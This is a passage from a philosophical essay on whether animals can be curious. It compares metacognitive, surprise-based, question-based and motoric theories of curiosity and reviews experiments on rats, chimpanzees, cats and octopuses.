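If curiosity *always* required this awareness, infants and animals might not have it. They explore, but they may be unable to think about their own ignorance, so their exploring might only look like curiosity. İnan takes this possibility seriously but doesn't commit to it. He imagines a caveman with no language who has lost his axe. The caveman can represent the axe and places, so perhaps he can combine the two into something like *the location of Axe*. Not being able to fill in the location irritates him, and he starts searching. He hasn't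 reflected on his ignorance, and he wants his axe, not knowledge. İnan says that some may prefer to call this "proto-curiosity", and that animals and infants may have it too.

The example would be better if the caveman wanted only to find out. Someone who looks for an axe to use it isn't curious in the strict sense, however reflective he is. We could instead imagine that the caveman hears a strange noise from a cave and can represent *the thing in there* without knowing what it is.

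In an earlier chapter, published in Fairweather's (2014) collection *Virtue Epistemology Naturalized*, İnan explains that even this simple curiosity requires a creature to be able to represent something unknown to it and try to find it. The caveman meets this requirement. For İnan, being drawn to new things isn't enough, so a rat sniffing through fresh bedding may not meet it if the rat is only attracted to unfamiliar smells.

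İnan sets a stricter requirement for curiosity about *whether* something is so, such as whether there is liquid water on Mars. He thinks that only beings that can reflect on the fallibility of their beliefs can be curious in this way. Williamson objected that someone with no awareness of their own fallibility could still be curious about what is inside a box. İnan agrees, because this is a "what" question. On his view, an infant might be curious about what is in the box but not about whether it contains a rattle. This is a strange distinction, because when a dog looks behind the sofa for a ball, it is hard to say whether it is wondering where the ball is or whether the ball is behind the sofa, and neither seems to require a cleverer dog than the other.

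İnan and Whitcomb also disagree about what rules out curiosity. İnan thinks certainty does. A person who is certain that the earth is flat can't be curious whether it is, even though they don't know it. A person might also know that there are more than seven billion people in the world, be slightly less than certain, and still be curious about it. He admits that this sounds odd, but it fits the alarm clock example, since someone who keeps checking a clock they know is working is probably not certain that it is.

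Certainty seems to predict when people will stop being curious better than knowledge does. But it is less plausible than knowledge as the thing they wanted. Haziza observes that nobody is curious to be certain, and people who become certain of something false haven't found out what they wanted to know.

### The objection from the concept of knowledge

Kvanvig raised the main objection to the whole approach. A desire to know is a desire about one's own mind, and it seems to require a concept of knowledge, which rats and babies probably lack. Friedman and Peter Carruthers have used a similar argument to support theories on which a curious animal has only a question in mind.

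Whitcomb points out that Aristotle sometimes wanted H2O when he was thirsty, although he had never heard of hydrogen. He could want it because he had another concept of the same stuff, water. Perhaps a rat can likewise want knowledge through some other concept of it, but Whitcomb can't find a good candidate. It seems possible to be curious without any concept of knowing, ascertaining, or believing truly, and he concludes that curiosity requires no concept of whatever satisfies it.

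Whitcomb therefore gives up the assumption that a desire has to include a concept of what would satisfy it. On his view, a curious creature has a question in mind, such as *what is in the box*, and needs concepts only of the things the question is about. Knowledge is what satisfies the desire, so he calls curiosity "a desire at questions for knowledge". Haziza finds this implausible. Wanting to know what Bob is doing differs from wanting to see what he is doing, but it is hard to say how if the content of both desires is just the question *what is Bob doing?* Whitcomb could answer that they differ in what would satisfy them, though that means treating curiosity as an unusual sort of desire.

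Haziza prefers to say that animals can want to know things in the ordinary way. People say that a cat wants to look out of the window or that a baby wants to see what is under the bed, and these are also desires about the creature's own mental states. If our readiness to call cats curious is evidence that they are, then our readiness to attribute these desires to them should be evidence that they have them. That is fair, but one could equally conclude that neither is much evidence about cats.

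Haziza's other argument is better. Both sides accept that a curious animal can somehow detect that it doesn't know something, and that it investigates until it does. Haziza doesn't see why wanting to know should take more than that. In his view, an agent can have mental states about something, whatever concepts it lacks, if it can consistently detect whether that thing is the case and, when it isn't, can act in a way that reliably brings it about.

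This may be too generous. A thermostat detects when a room is cold and acts to warm it, but presumably doesn't want the room to be warm. Haziza can say that a thermostat isn't an agent, but then the argument depends heavily on what makes something an agent. It is also unclear what an animal detects when it "detects its ignorance". It may be responding to unfamiliarity or to its own hesitation, which usually accompany not knowing. The reply would be stronger if it explained how an animal could pursue knowledge by following a signal that stands in for it.

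### Nagel on surprise and thirst

Nagel offers an account of this kind, in which the signal is surprise. When a rat expects a corner of its cage to be empty but finds shredded paper there, surprise is its reaction to the difference, and it learns by correcting its prediction.

Nagel then proposes that, for a curious creature, surprise acts as a reward. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error, and means a signal that reinforces whatever behaviour led to it. This explains how surprise, which comes after a discovery, can motivate the search that comes before it. If looking into corners has led to surprises in the past, it comes to seem worthwhile. The surprises needn't be frequent. In Nagel's example, people may keep checking a mailbox that is usually empty.

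Surprise also tends to mark a gain in knowledge, because a creature is surprised when it had something wrong and can now correct it. So a creature with an appetite for surprise will generally end up knowing more. Television static helps show why the appetite is for surprise and not for information in general. Every frame is new and, in the engineer's sense, full of information. But viewers have no expectations about where the next dot will appear, so nothing on the screen surprises or teaches them, and they soon get bored.

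Finally, Nagel compares curiosity with thirst. Cells work best when the body's fluid balance stays within a narrow range, and thirst helps to keep it there. Neurons in the forebrain track this balance by measuring changes in the concentration of ions. When the body needs water, thirst is unpleasant and drinking is a pleasure. The purpose of thirst is to maintain the fluid balance of the whole body, not to produce a certain concentration of ions in the forebrain, which is only a convenient sign of that balance.

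In the same way, the brain detects surprise, and the function of curiosity is to help the creature gain knowledge faster than it otherwise would. An animal with no curiosity would still learn things while looking for food, as game-playing programs do while trying to win. If Nagel is right, a dog can be curious without understanding knowledge, just as it can be thirsty without understanding fluid balance.

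### Does surprise track knowledge well enough?

Illusions are an obvious problem. If a conjuror makes a ball seem to vanish in front of a dog, the dog may be surprised and come to believe something false. Nagel accepts that this happens and regards it as a failure of the sign, like a disease that disrupts thirst. That seems reasonable as long as such failures are uncommon, but how often they occur depends on the rest of the creature's mind and on where it lives. In his later paper, Whitcomb notes that curiosity leads to knowledge instead of false belief only under the right conditions, which may include a habit of weighing evidence properly or a healthy distrust of one's senses. Without such safeguards, a creature could often enjoy being surprised while learning very little.

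Surprise can also come without much learning. People who simply wanted surprises could keep flipping coins. Nagel contrasts this with an experiment in which Hsee and Ruan left people in a room with thirty trick pens. Ten had red stickers and always gave a mild shock when clicked, ten had green stickers and never did, and ten had yellow stickers and might or might not. In four minutes, participants clicked an average of 4.2 yellow pens, 1.7 green pens and 1.0 red pens. People who click a yellow pen learn something lasting about that pen, whereas a coin flip doesn't help them predict the next one.

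But people do get stuck flipping through television channels or playing pointless games. Nagel admits this, and it fits her account fairly well. If surprise is the immediate reward and knowledge is its purpose, people should sometimes chase surprise without gaining knowledge, much as they eat sweets that do them no good.

Expected answers are harder for her to explain. Suppose someone hears a noise upstairs, suspects the cat, goes to look, and finds the cat. They now know what made the noise and are no longer curious, but they aren't surprised in any ordinary sense. Perhaps losing the last of one's doubt is a tiny surprise. But if every removal of doubt counts as a surprise, "surprise" starts to mean the same thing as "learning", and the claim that learning produces surprise becomes much less informative.

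Lucky true beliefs raise a different issue. When the traveller gets the right time from a stopped clock, she catches her train just as if she had known it, so it isn't obvious why natural selection would favour knowledge over lucky true belief. Nagel can answer that the traveller will be wrong if she relies on the same clock an hour later, and that a creature that keeps correcting its errors will tend to replace lucky guesses with beliefs that are *safely* correct, meaning that they would also be true in similar situations. So over time the learning that curiosity speeds up leads to knowledge.

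That explains why curiosity tends to produce knowledge, but it would be equally true if the function of curiosity were to produce true beliefs and reliability were the best way to get many of them. It is hard to think of an observation of animals that would show which function curiosity has. The difference doesn't affect whether curiosity requires high intelligence, because the animal needs the same abilities either way.

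### Is that still a desire?

The comparison with thirst can also count against Nagel. A thirsty dog wants water. It would be strange to say that it wants the correct fluid balance, even though that is what thirst is for. Sexual desire presumably evolved because it led to offspring, but people who use contraception have the desire without wanting offspring. So perhaps a curious rat wants to explore, or to be surprised, and knowledge is only the benefit that explains why rats have that desire. Carruthers once made a similar comparison with fear, which leads animals to safety although they needn't have safety in mind.

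Haziza's principle might help here. The rat's brain responds to signs that the rat doesn't know something, and the rat acts in ways that reliably change this, so by his standard it can desire knowledge. But the dog's brain responds to signs that the dog is short of fluid, and the dog acts in ways that reliably restore its fluid balance, so by the same standard it can desire fluid balance. Some people will accept that, while others will take it as a sign that the standard is too low.

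Nagel therefore makes a stronger case that curiosity has the function of producing knowledge than that it is a desire for knowledge in the everyday sense. The distinction matters more for defining curiosity than for deciding whether rats have it. A rat that puts off eating to explore its bedding values something about the bedding, and if Nagel is right, what the rat values will normally lead it to knowledge.

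An appetite for surprise in general still seems like boredom, which Ross's account excludes because boredom has no particular object. Nagel needs the appetite to attach to particular things, so that the rat is drawn to a specific corner and loses interest once it has found out what is there. Learning from rewards can partly explain this attachment, since it makes particular actions in particular situations seem valuable.

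### How much intelligence each version needs

On Nagel's version, a curious creature needs expectations, a way to detect when they are wrong, and the ability to learn from rewards. Anything that learns by correcting its predictions already has most of this. A curious creature also finds surprise rewarding, which is a matter of what it values rather than how clever it is, so two animals could be equally good at learning and differ only in whether they enjoy it.

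Haziza's version requires a little more, because the creature must register that it doesn't know something before it finds out. How much more depends on whether a crude signal such as hesitation is enough. For Whitcomb, the creature must be capable of knowledge and have concepts of whatever its questions are about. On this view, a rat can be curious about what is in a box but not about whether there is a largest prime number. Greater intelligence would let the rat be curious about more things, but would not be what makes it curious.

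Of the four versions, only İnan's might exclude most animals. If curiosity always requires awareness of one's own ignorance, it requires metacognition, which may exclude human infants too. Under his weaker version, the caveman can be curious, and perhaps so can any animal that can represent a thing without knowing what or where it is. But even the stricter version doesn't require high intelligence. A small child who can think "I might be wrong about that" meets İnan's condition for wondering whether something is so, but may still be unable to plan a trip to the shops.

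## Curiosity as a question or an urge to investigate

When two chimpanzees threaten each other, a third may look up to see who will win. It seems possible to be curious in this way without thinking about knowledge, and two theories try to describe how. On the question view, the onlooker has a question in mind, *who will win*, and a desire-like attitude towards it that makes her watch. On the motoric theory, curiosity is an urge to look, approach, sniff or handle, so she needn't have a question in mind. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has defended both, starting with the question view.

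### Questions in place of statements

Most attitudes that philosophers discuss have a proposition as their content, meaning something that can be true or false. If Alice believes that the bus is late, the content of her belief is the proposition that the bus is late. In *Question-Directed Attitudes*, Jane Friedman (2013) argues that curiosity, wondering, investigating and suspending judgement have questions as their content instead.

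English grammar gives some support to Friedman's view that curiosity has questions as its contents. Alice can be curious about whether dogs wag their tails, or about why they do, but it makes no sense to call her curious that dogs wag their tails. She can *know* both why they do it and that they do it. Friedman doesn't rely much on this evidence. "Curious" usually needs the word "about", which can't introduce a "that" clause. Alice can also have beliefs about who robbed the bank, and nobody concludes from this that beliefs have questions as their contents. So Friedman considers what else the content of curiosity could be and argues that the other candidates fail.

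She explains what a question is in terms of its answers, using two assumptions from Hamblin's 1958 work. The first is that answers are statements, and the second is that the possible complete answers to a question exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Suppose only Alice, Bill and Carl could have gone to a party. The question of who went then has eight complete answers, one for each combination of guests, including no guests at all. "Alice went" is a partial answer, which rules out four of the eight. A question isn't itself true or false, and one family of theories identifies it with the set of its answers.

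Carruthers applied the question view to animals in 2018. Nagel quotes his example of a monkey that looks to see which of two hiding places contains food. The content of its state is *where the food is*. To have that state, the monkey needs some concept of food, and Carruthers sets a low standard for concepts, on which an animal has one if it can identify some foodstuffs. It also needs something like the concept *where*. It doesn't need a concept of knowing, which is just as well, since researchers disagree about whether even monkeys can represent states of mind. (A monkey looking for its dinner isn't curious in the strict sense, so the chimpanzee is a better example.)

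In this first version, curiosity makes the monkey look, and it gains knowledge by looking, but nothing in the monkey registers whether it has learned anything. That is a problem if animals can get better at satisfying their curiosity. A hungry animal learns new ways to get food because eating when hungry is pleasant. A rat that searches its bedding and finds only shredded paper gets no food, so for it to learn that searching was worthwhile, its brain must somehow register that it found something out.

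### How a brain might register ignorance

Carruthers accepted this point in *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024). He grants that the metacognitive view is partly right and tries to explain how creatures with no conception of minds can still be curious. He now thinks animals have signals that amount to *not known* and *learning is happening*.

There is a second reason to look for a signal of this kind. Carruthers thinks all affective states start with an appraisal, and the obvious appraisal to start curiosity is that one doesn't know something. But if an animal has to judge that it doesn't know who will win before it can be curious, the question view requires metacognition after all.

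Carruthers first answered that ignorance can cause curiosity without the animal representing its ignorance. He relied on a common model of how brains recognise things and make predictions. In this model, each candidate recognition or prediction has its own population of neurons, whose activity builds up as evidence for it comes in. The populations inhibit one another, and the first to reach a threshold determines the outcome. Raising the threshold makes decisions slower but more reliable.

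Suppose a female chimpanzee hears the top-ranking male threaten an adolescent. One population of neurons represents a win for the male, and another represents a win for the adolescent. Given what she has seen before, the first population quickly reaches the threshold, and she loses interest. If the second-ranking male threatens the top-ranking one instead, the two populations inhibit each other, and neither reaches the threshold. If the outcome is relevant to her, this failure makes her curious. So far, her brain represents only the two possible outcomes of the fight.

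On this answer, the brain would have to wait for some deadline to pass before treating the lack of a winner as a failure, but people and animals often become curious almost at once. Carruthers therefore added another population, which grows more active when the others are making little progress and competes with them to reach the threshold. As a precedent, he cites Dufau and colleagues, who successfully modelled how people decide, as fast as they can, whether a string of letters is a word. Their model has a separate population for "not a word", which grows more active as recognition fails.

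His main illustration is a cat that comes across an unfamiliar mechanical toy. The noise attracts the cat's attention, and its failure to recognise the toy produces a prediction error. The toy is about the size of a mouse and moves a little like one, so the population for mice becomes partly active, and so do the populations for balls and for paper on a string. The mouse population prepares the cat to stalk, pounce and bite, the ball population prepares it to pat and chase, and the paper-on-a-string population prepares it to chase and bite.

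Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the threshold is 100. The mouse population climbs to 40, the ball population to 35 and the paper population to 20. They then stop rising, because the toy matches none of them well and each inhibits the others. Meanwhile the *not known* population keeps climbing and reaches 100. It too prepares the cat to act, in this case to watch the toy, approach it cautiously and pat it. If the toy had been a mouse, the mouse population would have reached 100 first, and the cat would have pounced.

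Carruthers thinks the winning population represents the cat's ignorance. It is active when recognition fails, so it carries information about ignorance, and this information makes the cat's cautious behaviour appropriate. The signal indicates that something is unknown and directs the cat to investigate. Carruthers calls this "model-free" metacognition because it doesn't depend on even the simplest model of the cat's own mind or anyone else's. The cat needn't understand that it knows some things and not others.

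One could also say that the population represents something about the toy, such as that it is none of the familiar things, in which case there would be no metacognition, even of an innocent kind. It is hard to see what evidence would favour one description over the other, but both require only that the cat sort familiar objects into kinds and respond differently when the sorting fails.

### From a signal to an urge

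In a later draft, *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, Carruthers keeps the signal of ignorance but drops the question. One of his reasons is that even the concept *where* is quite demanding for a simple creature. Insects can represent particular places and directions, but that isn't the same as representing location in general.

Carruthers builds the new theory from features that he thinks all affective states share. When someone sees a grizzly bear approaching, the appraisal of danger triggers an impulse to run, before any decision, and makes the bear's approach seem bad. Such impulses can be very general. Carruthers cites an experiment in which Krieglmeyer and colleagues had people press keys to move a figure up or down a screen, depending on whether a word in the middle was a noun or an adjective. Although the word's pleasantness was irrelevant to the task, people were faster when they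 had to move the figure towards a pleasant word or away from an unpleasant one, whether the movement was up or down. They seem to have had an automatic impulse to approach pleasant words and avoid unpleasant ones, which they could carry out with either key.

In the cat's case, the signal of ignorance triggers impulses to watch, approach, sniff and pat. As with other movements, the brain predicts what these will look and feel like and evaluates the predictions, weighing effort against expected reward. Carruthers suggests that investigative movements start with a positive value that experience can raise or lower. So approaching the toy seems attractive, and the cat does it unless it has something better to do or is too frightened.

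As the cat gets to know the toy, the signal of ignorance weakens. Learning about the toy is rewarding, which makes the cat more willing to investigate strange objects in future, but its interest in this one fades because there is less left to learn. The cat never has to represent learning as its goal.

The claim that learning is rewarding is important to the theory, because without it, an urge to look that fades with familiarity could be a mere reflex. Experimenters could distinguish curiosity from a reflex by testing whether an animal will learn a new action, such as pressing a lever, just to see an unfamiliar object.

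### Three arguments against questions

Carruthers's first argument against the question view is that curiosity fades by degrees. A young rat in an unfamiliar maze runs up and down the corridors and slowly loses interest as it learns the layout. Suppose its question is *what is near here?* Carruthers says that if a visitor to a city asks this and hears that there is an Adventist church a block away, the visitor has an answer. By the same reasoning, the first thing the rat learned about the maze should have ended its curiosity.

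Carruthers considers the reply that what people mean by a question depends on the situation. A visitor who has just agreed to go for lunch wants to hear about restaurants and cafés, not the church, while someone viewing a house might want to hear about the church, the playground and the bus stop. Answers to such questions can be more or less complete. He accepts this, but he thinks the rat's question would have to be something like *what the main landmarks are around here, in enough detail to get about later*, and he doubts that a rat's mind contains anything so elaborate.

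The first argument is weak. Friedman starts from an account of answers on which the church is only a partial answer, because a complete one would cover everything nearby. A simple question can therefore take a long time to answer. Curiosity can also fade while its question stays the same. Someone who wonders whether a friend passed an exam may become less curious with each hint that she passed, though the question has only two answers and no hint settles it. Other desires vary in strength while their content stays the same, so it would be odd if an attitude towards a question couldn't.

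His second argument is that questions carry no valence. A slice of cake can seem good and a bear's approach can seem bad, but it is unclear what it would mean for the question of *what the bear will do* to seem good or bad. Some questions are better than others because their answers would be more enlightening, but to value a question for that reason, an animal would have to estimate how much it would learn from the answer, which is again metacognition. Carruthers allows the reply that valence belongs to the state of curiosity and not to its content, since curiosity is unpleasant when frustrated and rewarding when satisfied.

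He thinks this reply conflicts with his third argument, that people and animals weigh their curiosity against other things they care about. Someone who meets a bear may be both curious about what it will do and afraid of it. Many researchers who study decisions think we compare different kinds of options by their valence. If the question has no valence, it is hard to see how the person weighs curiosity against fear. The person could imagine how rewarding it would be to find out what the bear does next, but a creature that did this would be thinking about its own learning.

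The motoric theory solves this problem easily, because the person can compare how attractive staying to watch seems with how attractive running away seems. But a defender of the question view can adopt the same solution. Carruthers himself says that question theorists should agree that curiosity triggers investigative actions, and that the brain evaluates the drawbacks and rewards of those actions. If they agree, staying to watch has a valence on their theory too, and they don't need to give the question one.

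The remaining argument is from simplicity. If the signal, the urge and the reward explain everything a curious animal does, we don't need to suppose that it also asks a question. Carruthers doesn't mind people saying that a rat exploring a maze *implicitly* asks what is around it, but he regards this as a comment on the real explanation rather than part of it.

The theory may involve more of a question than Carruthers allows. When the two males threaten each other, the onlooker has one population of neurons for each outcome. The outcomes exclude each other and, ignoring draws, cover all the possibilities, which is how Hamblin characterised the answers to a question. If she represents both outcomes and is curious because neither representation has prevailed over the other, it is unclear what else she would need to have the question *who will win* in mind. Carruthers would want a separate symbol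 for the question itself, but others may find that too strict. The cat example fits less well because the toy is not a mouse, a ball or paper on a string, so the cat's candidates don't include the right answer.

Questions also help specify what a creature is curious *about*. Two cats might walk up to the same box and sniff it, one curious about what is inside and the other about how to get in. At first, they have the same urge and find the same movements attractive. Carruthers can say that different things would satisfy them, or that different candidates are competing in their brains. That seems right, but it explains the difference in terms of possible answers, as a defender of the question view would.

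### Curiosity before any surprise

Nagel wrote her objections against the question view, but most of them also apply to the motoric theory, because it relies on the same signal of ignorance. Carruthers holds that curiosity nearly always begins with a prediction error. Nagel replies that curious animals look for surprises before anything has puzzled them. For example, the hungry rat that explores its fresh bedding before eating need not have found anything surprising there. Rats will even cross an electrified floor to explore somewhere new.

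Carruthers could answer that fresh bedding looks and smells different from what the rat left behind, so there probably was a prediction error. The electrified floor is harder to explain, because a rat can't fail to recognise things it hasn't met yet. The motoric theory gives him an option that the question view didn't. If exploratory movements have a positive value from the start, and experience has raised it, the rat may find it attractive to go somewhere new even with nothing particular to investigate. But this explanation relies little on a signal of ignorance. It is close to Nagel's own account, in which past surprises make searching seem worthwhile.

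She also gives the example of a sealed envelope that someone has promised not to open. After three days on the hall table it looks the same, yet curiosity about its contents keeps growing. This is only partly a problem for Carruthers, because the contents are still unfamiliar even though the envelope isn't, and several guesses about them can compete without any of them winning. He still has to explain why the competition starts again when nothing has changed. He admits that spontaneous curiosity is harder for him to explain, and suggests that it works like mind-wandering. Ideas become active without our noticing, the brain checks them for relevance, and the relevant ones become conscious. A guess about the contents could come up in this way and lose again to the signal of ignorance.

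That explains why curiosity about the letter returns, but not why it gets stronger. Perhaps the promise makes it stronger. Carruthers thinks suppressing an urge is unpleasant, like not scratching an itch, and the person in the hall has to suppress this one every time they walk past.

Another objection, from Nagel's lecture handout *Knowledge and surprise* (2023), is that Carruthers's appeal to relevance turns curiosity into a diluted version of ordinary inquiry. Since ignorance alone isn't enough to make a creature curious, Carruthers adds that it must also strike the creature as relevant to its goals, values or interests. In his example, a park visitor notices something moving in a tree and goes closer because she likes nature programmes, while another visitor might walk on. He thinks ordinary practical inquiry serves current goals in the same way that curiosity serves long-standing interests.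 But the people who risked a shock by clicking pens with yellow stickers presumably had no long-standing interest in pens.

The motoric theory can partly explain the pens. In presenting it, Carruthers says that infants' curiosity responds partly to novelty of any kind and partly to favoured subjects such as faces, speech and anything that moves by itself. If adults keep some of the general interest in novelty, a bored person might click a pen just because they can't tell what it will do. But if almost anything unknown can count as relevant, relevance no longer explains why people ignore most of what they don't know. Nagel instead proposes that curiosity responds to whether there is something manageable to learn, which seems to explain the pens better. The visitor in the park might be curious for both reasons, since someone who watches nature programmes also knows enough to identify the animal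 if she gets a better look.

Nagel also doubts that old habits of investigation can explain new behaviour. When experimenters put rubber tubing into an anteater's cage, the anteater stuck its long tongue inside the tubing, which it had probably not practised. Carruthers can reply that motor impulses are general. An impulse to approach or probe something doesn't determine which part of the body to use, and an anteater will naturally use its tongue. A way of getting information that resembled nothing the animal had done before would be better evidence that it had a question in mind and was working out how to answer it.

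### Feelings of not knowing

Goupil and Proust's *Curiosity as a metacognitive feeling* (2023) offers a theory that Carruthers regards as close to his own. As he summarises it, an animal's brain signals, without using concepts, that it needs information. These signals give rise to a distinctive feeling, which drives what the animal does next. Having a name on the tip of one's tongue is a familiar human example of a metacognitive feeling.

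Carruthers agrees about the signals but gives the feeling a smaller role. He thinks that the feeling helps explain why people say they are curious, but that the signal can trigger the urge to investigate without it. He also thinks metacognitive feelings are unlikely to be as widespread among animals as curiosity is. This second reason will persuade only those who already agree that curiosity is widespread. Someone who doubts that insects have such feelings could just as well conclude that insects aren't curious.

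In both theories, a signal of ignorance leads to investigation, so they make similar predictions about what animals do. They differ over whether curiosity has to be felt, and experiments on people could provide better evidence about that. Evidence that a signal of ignorance led people to look for information when they felt no curiosity would give Carruthers some support, although Goupil and Proust might deny that such people were curious.

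### Curiosity about the origin of the universe

If curiosity is fundamentally an urge to approach and handle things, it isn't obvious how a person could be curious about how the universe began or what causes global warming. In the last part of *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, Carruthers answers that learning gradually extends the urge to new actions and new topics.

He begins with babies, who in their first months can do little more than look, and who look longest at things they can learn from. Once they can grasp and toddle, they pick things up, put them in their mouths and walk over to whatever interests them. Some of these actions may be innate. They repeat others because earlier attempts led to learning, which was rewarding.

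On this theory, asking a question is another such action. A parent reading aloud reaches a turning point in the story and says, "What will little-bear do? Let's turn the page and find out." The child is already curious and the next page satisfies that curiosity, so the child learns that the words "what will" go with finding out. Children can also learn by watching others. A child might hear one parent ask the other over a video call, "When will you be home?" and notice that the question gets a useful reply. On the question view, by contrast, the child already has an attitude towards a question and only has to learn to put it into words.

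Curiosity about topics spreads in a similar way. Learning a little about the stars is rewarding, which makes books and conversations about them more attractive. These lead to more learning and more curiosity, until there isn't much left to find out. The topics a child becomes curious about depend on what the family talks about and what the child happens to do well at in school. This plausibly explains why one person becomes fascinated by cosmology and another by steam engines.

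It also covers the urge to look at the aftermath of a car crash, which seems hard to explain on any theory that says curiosity makes things attractive. Carruthers suggests that terrible events produce an especially strong signal of ignorance, because in the past it was important to learn about them. Looking away takes effort, and people may also expect to learn a lot by looking. Either could outweigh the horror they expect to feel.

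The account explains less about what a person is curious about. Two students might read the same astronomy book with the same eagerness, one curious about how the universe began and the other about how it will end. They have learned to find the same actions attractive, but the first will be disappointed if the book has no chapter on the Big Bang. People can also be curious when they have no idea how to investigate. Someone might lie in bed wondering what, if anything, came before the Big Bang. Carruthers counts directing attention and searching memory as actions, so he can say that this person has an urge to keep thinking. But the urge is to think about something in particular, and the simplest way to specify it would be to state the question.

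A mixed theory might therefore be best, in which curiosity is an urge to investigate in infants and most animals, and also involves questions in people who have learned to ask them. Carruthers would prefer one theory for humans and animals alike, but his main argument for leaving questions out is that they add nothing to the explanation, and here they seem to add something.

Questions could also enter human inquiry after curiosity has begun. *Intentions and Inquiry* (2025) argues that the central mental state in inquiry is an intention to answer a question, not curiosity or wonder. That fits an employee who counts reams of paper for his boss without being curious about them. It would also allow for an astronomer who first feels an urge to keep looking at a strange object and only later settles on a question to answer. The question would then be part of her research plan rather than her curiosity,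 which might be much like a cat's.

Some human curiosity may not fit the question view. In *Two kinds of curiosity* (2023), Dover argues that philosophers miss the distinctive character of "erotic curiosity" when they treat curiosity as a desire that the answer to a question would satisfy. Friedman's grammatical examples also allow for a broader kind of curiosity, since Alice can be curious about dogs without having a particular question about them. The motoric theory can accommodate this more easily, because Alice may simply find it attractive to watch dogs, stroke them and read about them, whatever she learns.

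Even if adult human curiosity always involves a question, the cat's might not. A cosmologist needs language and years of education to be curious about the first second of the universe. On Carruthers's theory, she needs them to pick out the topic and to know how to investigate it. The signal that she doesn't know, and the reward when she learns, could be the same as in a baby staring at a new toy.

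## Do animals explore for the sake of learning?

Nagel and Carruthers disagree about what goes on in a curious animal, but both think exploring has a motive of its own. Many early psychologists would have doubted this. A rat exploring its cage might be looking for food, checking for danger, working off energy, or repeating something that once led to a meal.

To rule out one of these explanations, an experimenter has to remove or vary the other motive and see whether the animal's exploring changes. Some experiments on rats and octopuses do this quite well. It is harder to show that animals explore to learn and not just for a change of scene.

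### Food and the habits it teaches

In a 1925 paper, Dashiell described rats that explored fresh bedding after a day without food. Food was openly available in the cage, so a rat that only wanted to eat had no need to search. But H. W. Nissen, who studied motivation in rats at Columbia University, cautioned against taking such an uncontrolled observation too seriously. He had also seen rats make a hurried but thorough survey of their own cage after ten or fifteen minutes away, even when nothing in it had changed. Without a comparison group that returned to its old bedding, it is hard to tell how much of the exploration was due to the new bedding.

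Warden (1931), in *Animal Motivation*, included an experiment in which Nissen measured rats' urge to explore by counting how often they left a starting box and crossed a grid that gave them electric shocks to reach a small maze. The maze contained wood shavings, corks, wooden blocks and a rubber mat. The twenty male rats came straight from roomy cages with plenty of food and water. Nissen first let each rat into the maze twice, for ten seconds each time, so that it had some idea of what was there. The test lasted 20 minutes, and after each crossing he left the rat in the maze for eight to ten seconds before returning it to the start. Other rats in the same project crossed the same grid to reach other things.

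| Rats | Across the grid | Average crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Males with plenty of food and water | The maze | 6.0 |
| Males straight from a supply of food | Food | 2.7 |
| Males straight from a supply of water | Water | 3.7 |
| Males at their most sexually active | A small empty compartment | 3.0 |
| Both sexes at their most sexually active | A rat of the opposite sex | 13.8 |
| Both sexes after three days without food | Food | 18.2 |
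| Both sexes after a day without water | Water | 20.4 |
| Mothers soon after giving birth | Their litter | 22.4 |

Rats with no need of food or water still crossed about three times, perhaps to look at the compartment on the other side, so only two or three of the six crossings are evidence of an urge to explore the maze. All twenty rats in the maze group crossed at least once, but eleven crossed four times or fewer and one crossed 23 times. Without that rat, the average drops to about 5.1. Nissen put the chance of a real difference at 92% to 99.6%, depending on the comparison group, and admitted that the result wasn't completely reliable.

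Hunger and thirst can't easily explain the extra crossings, since these rats had just left food and water and the maze contained neither. Warden ranked exploration as the weakest drive in the project, but the comparison was unfair because the hungriest rats had gone days without food, whereas Nissen did nothing to strengthen the urge to explore. He thought that shutting the rats in a small opaque box beforehand would probably have raised their scores.

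An animal that isn't hungry might still explore out of habit. Nissen suggested that hunger may first set off random movements, some of which lead to food, so that new places become attractive by association. His own rats probably hadn't learned this, because they had lived in uniform cages where exploring brought no particular reward. Nagel describes a clearer case from 1934, in which Dennis's rats explored mazes systematically even though they had never eaten outside their home cages. She also quotes Willard Small, who wrote in 1899 that by three weeks of age a rat's curiosity is "inordinate and overbalances fear". A rat that young has had little chance to learn where food comes from. If the search for food explains all this exploring, the rats must have inherited the tendency to explore, which is compatible with curiosity.

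### Exercise or novelty

Nissen's maze gave the rats more to investigate, but the area beyond the grid was also about six times as large as in the other tests. Perhaps the rats just wanted exercise. Nissen replied that they had had plenty of exercise in their cages and could move about freely in the starting box. Since the box was only ten inches across, this isn't very convincing. A large, empty and familiar enclosure beyond the grid would have been a better comparison.

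Experiments on the order in which rats visit places deal with this problem better. In a T- or Y-shaped maze, a rat that has just explored the left branch will usually take the right one if the experimenter puts it back at the fork. Restlessness can't explain that, because the rat gets as much exercise either way. But the rat might be tired of turning left and prefer to turn right, wherever that leads.

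Montgomery in 1952 and Sutherland in 1957 tested whether rats that alternate between the left and right forks of a maze are avoiding a repeated movement or seeking a newer place. In some of the mazes, both forks quickly led to the same destination. Rats that were only avoiding a repeated movement should have kept alternating, but Nagel reports that the rats no longer strongly preferred the path they hadn't just taken. They therefore seem to be attracted to places that are relatively new to them.

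Food is still a possible reason. Nagel points out that the longer a forager has been away from a place, the more likely it is that food has appeared there. Dennis's rats had never found food in a maze, so they hadn't learned to alternate for that reason, but natural selection may have favoured alternation because it helps with foraging. A rat could also alternate without finding learning rewarding, by following a very simple rule such as avoiding whichever place is fresher in its memory. Alternation is therefore better evidence of what guides a rat's exploring than of what reward, if any, the rat gets from it.

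### Handling things that aren't food

An animal that bites or handles a strange object may be trying to find out whether the object is edible. Surveys in which zoo animals chew on wooden blocks are therefore hard to interpret. This problem is particularly relevant to octopuses, which approach nearly everything. Aristotle called the octopus stupid because it will come up to a man's hand in the water.

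Kuba and colleagues addressed the problem in 2006 by varying how hungry the octopuses were. In the experiments that Nagel describes, they dropped shellfish and plastic toys of about the same size, shaped like cubes and snowflakes, into the tanks. The octopuses approached everything within minutes and usually felt it with an arm or two. They were more likely to feel the shellfish when hungry, but they felt the toys equally often whether hungry or full.

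If the octopuses had mistaken the toys for food, hunger should have made the toys more attractive too. The experiment found no such difference, which is often weak evidence because an experiment may be too small to detect one. But hunger did change how the octopuses handled shellfish, so it isn't obvious why it wouldn't also have changed how they handled things they mistook for food.

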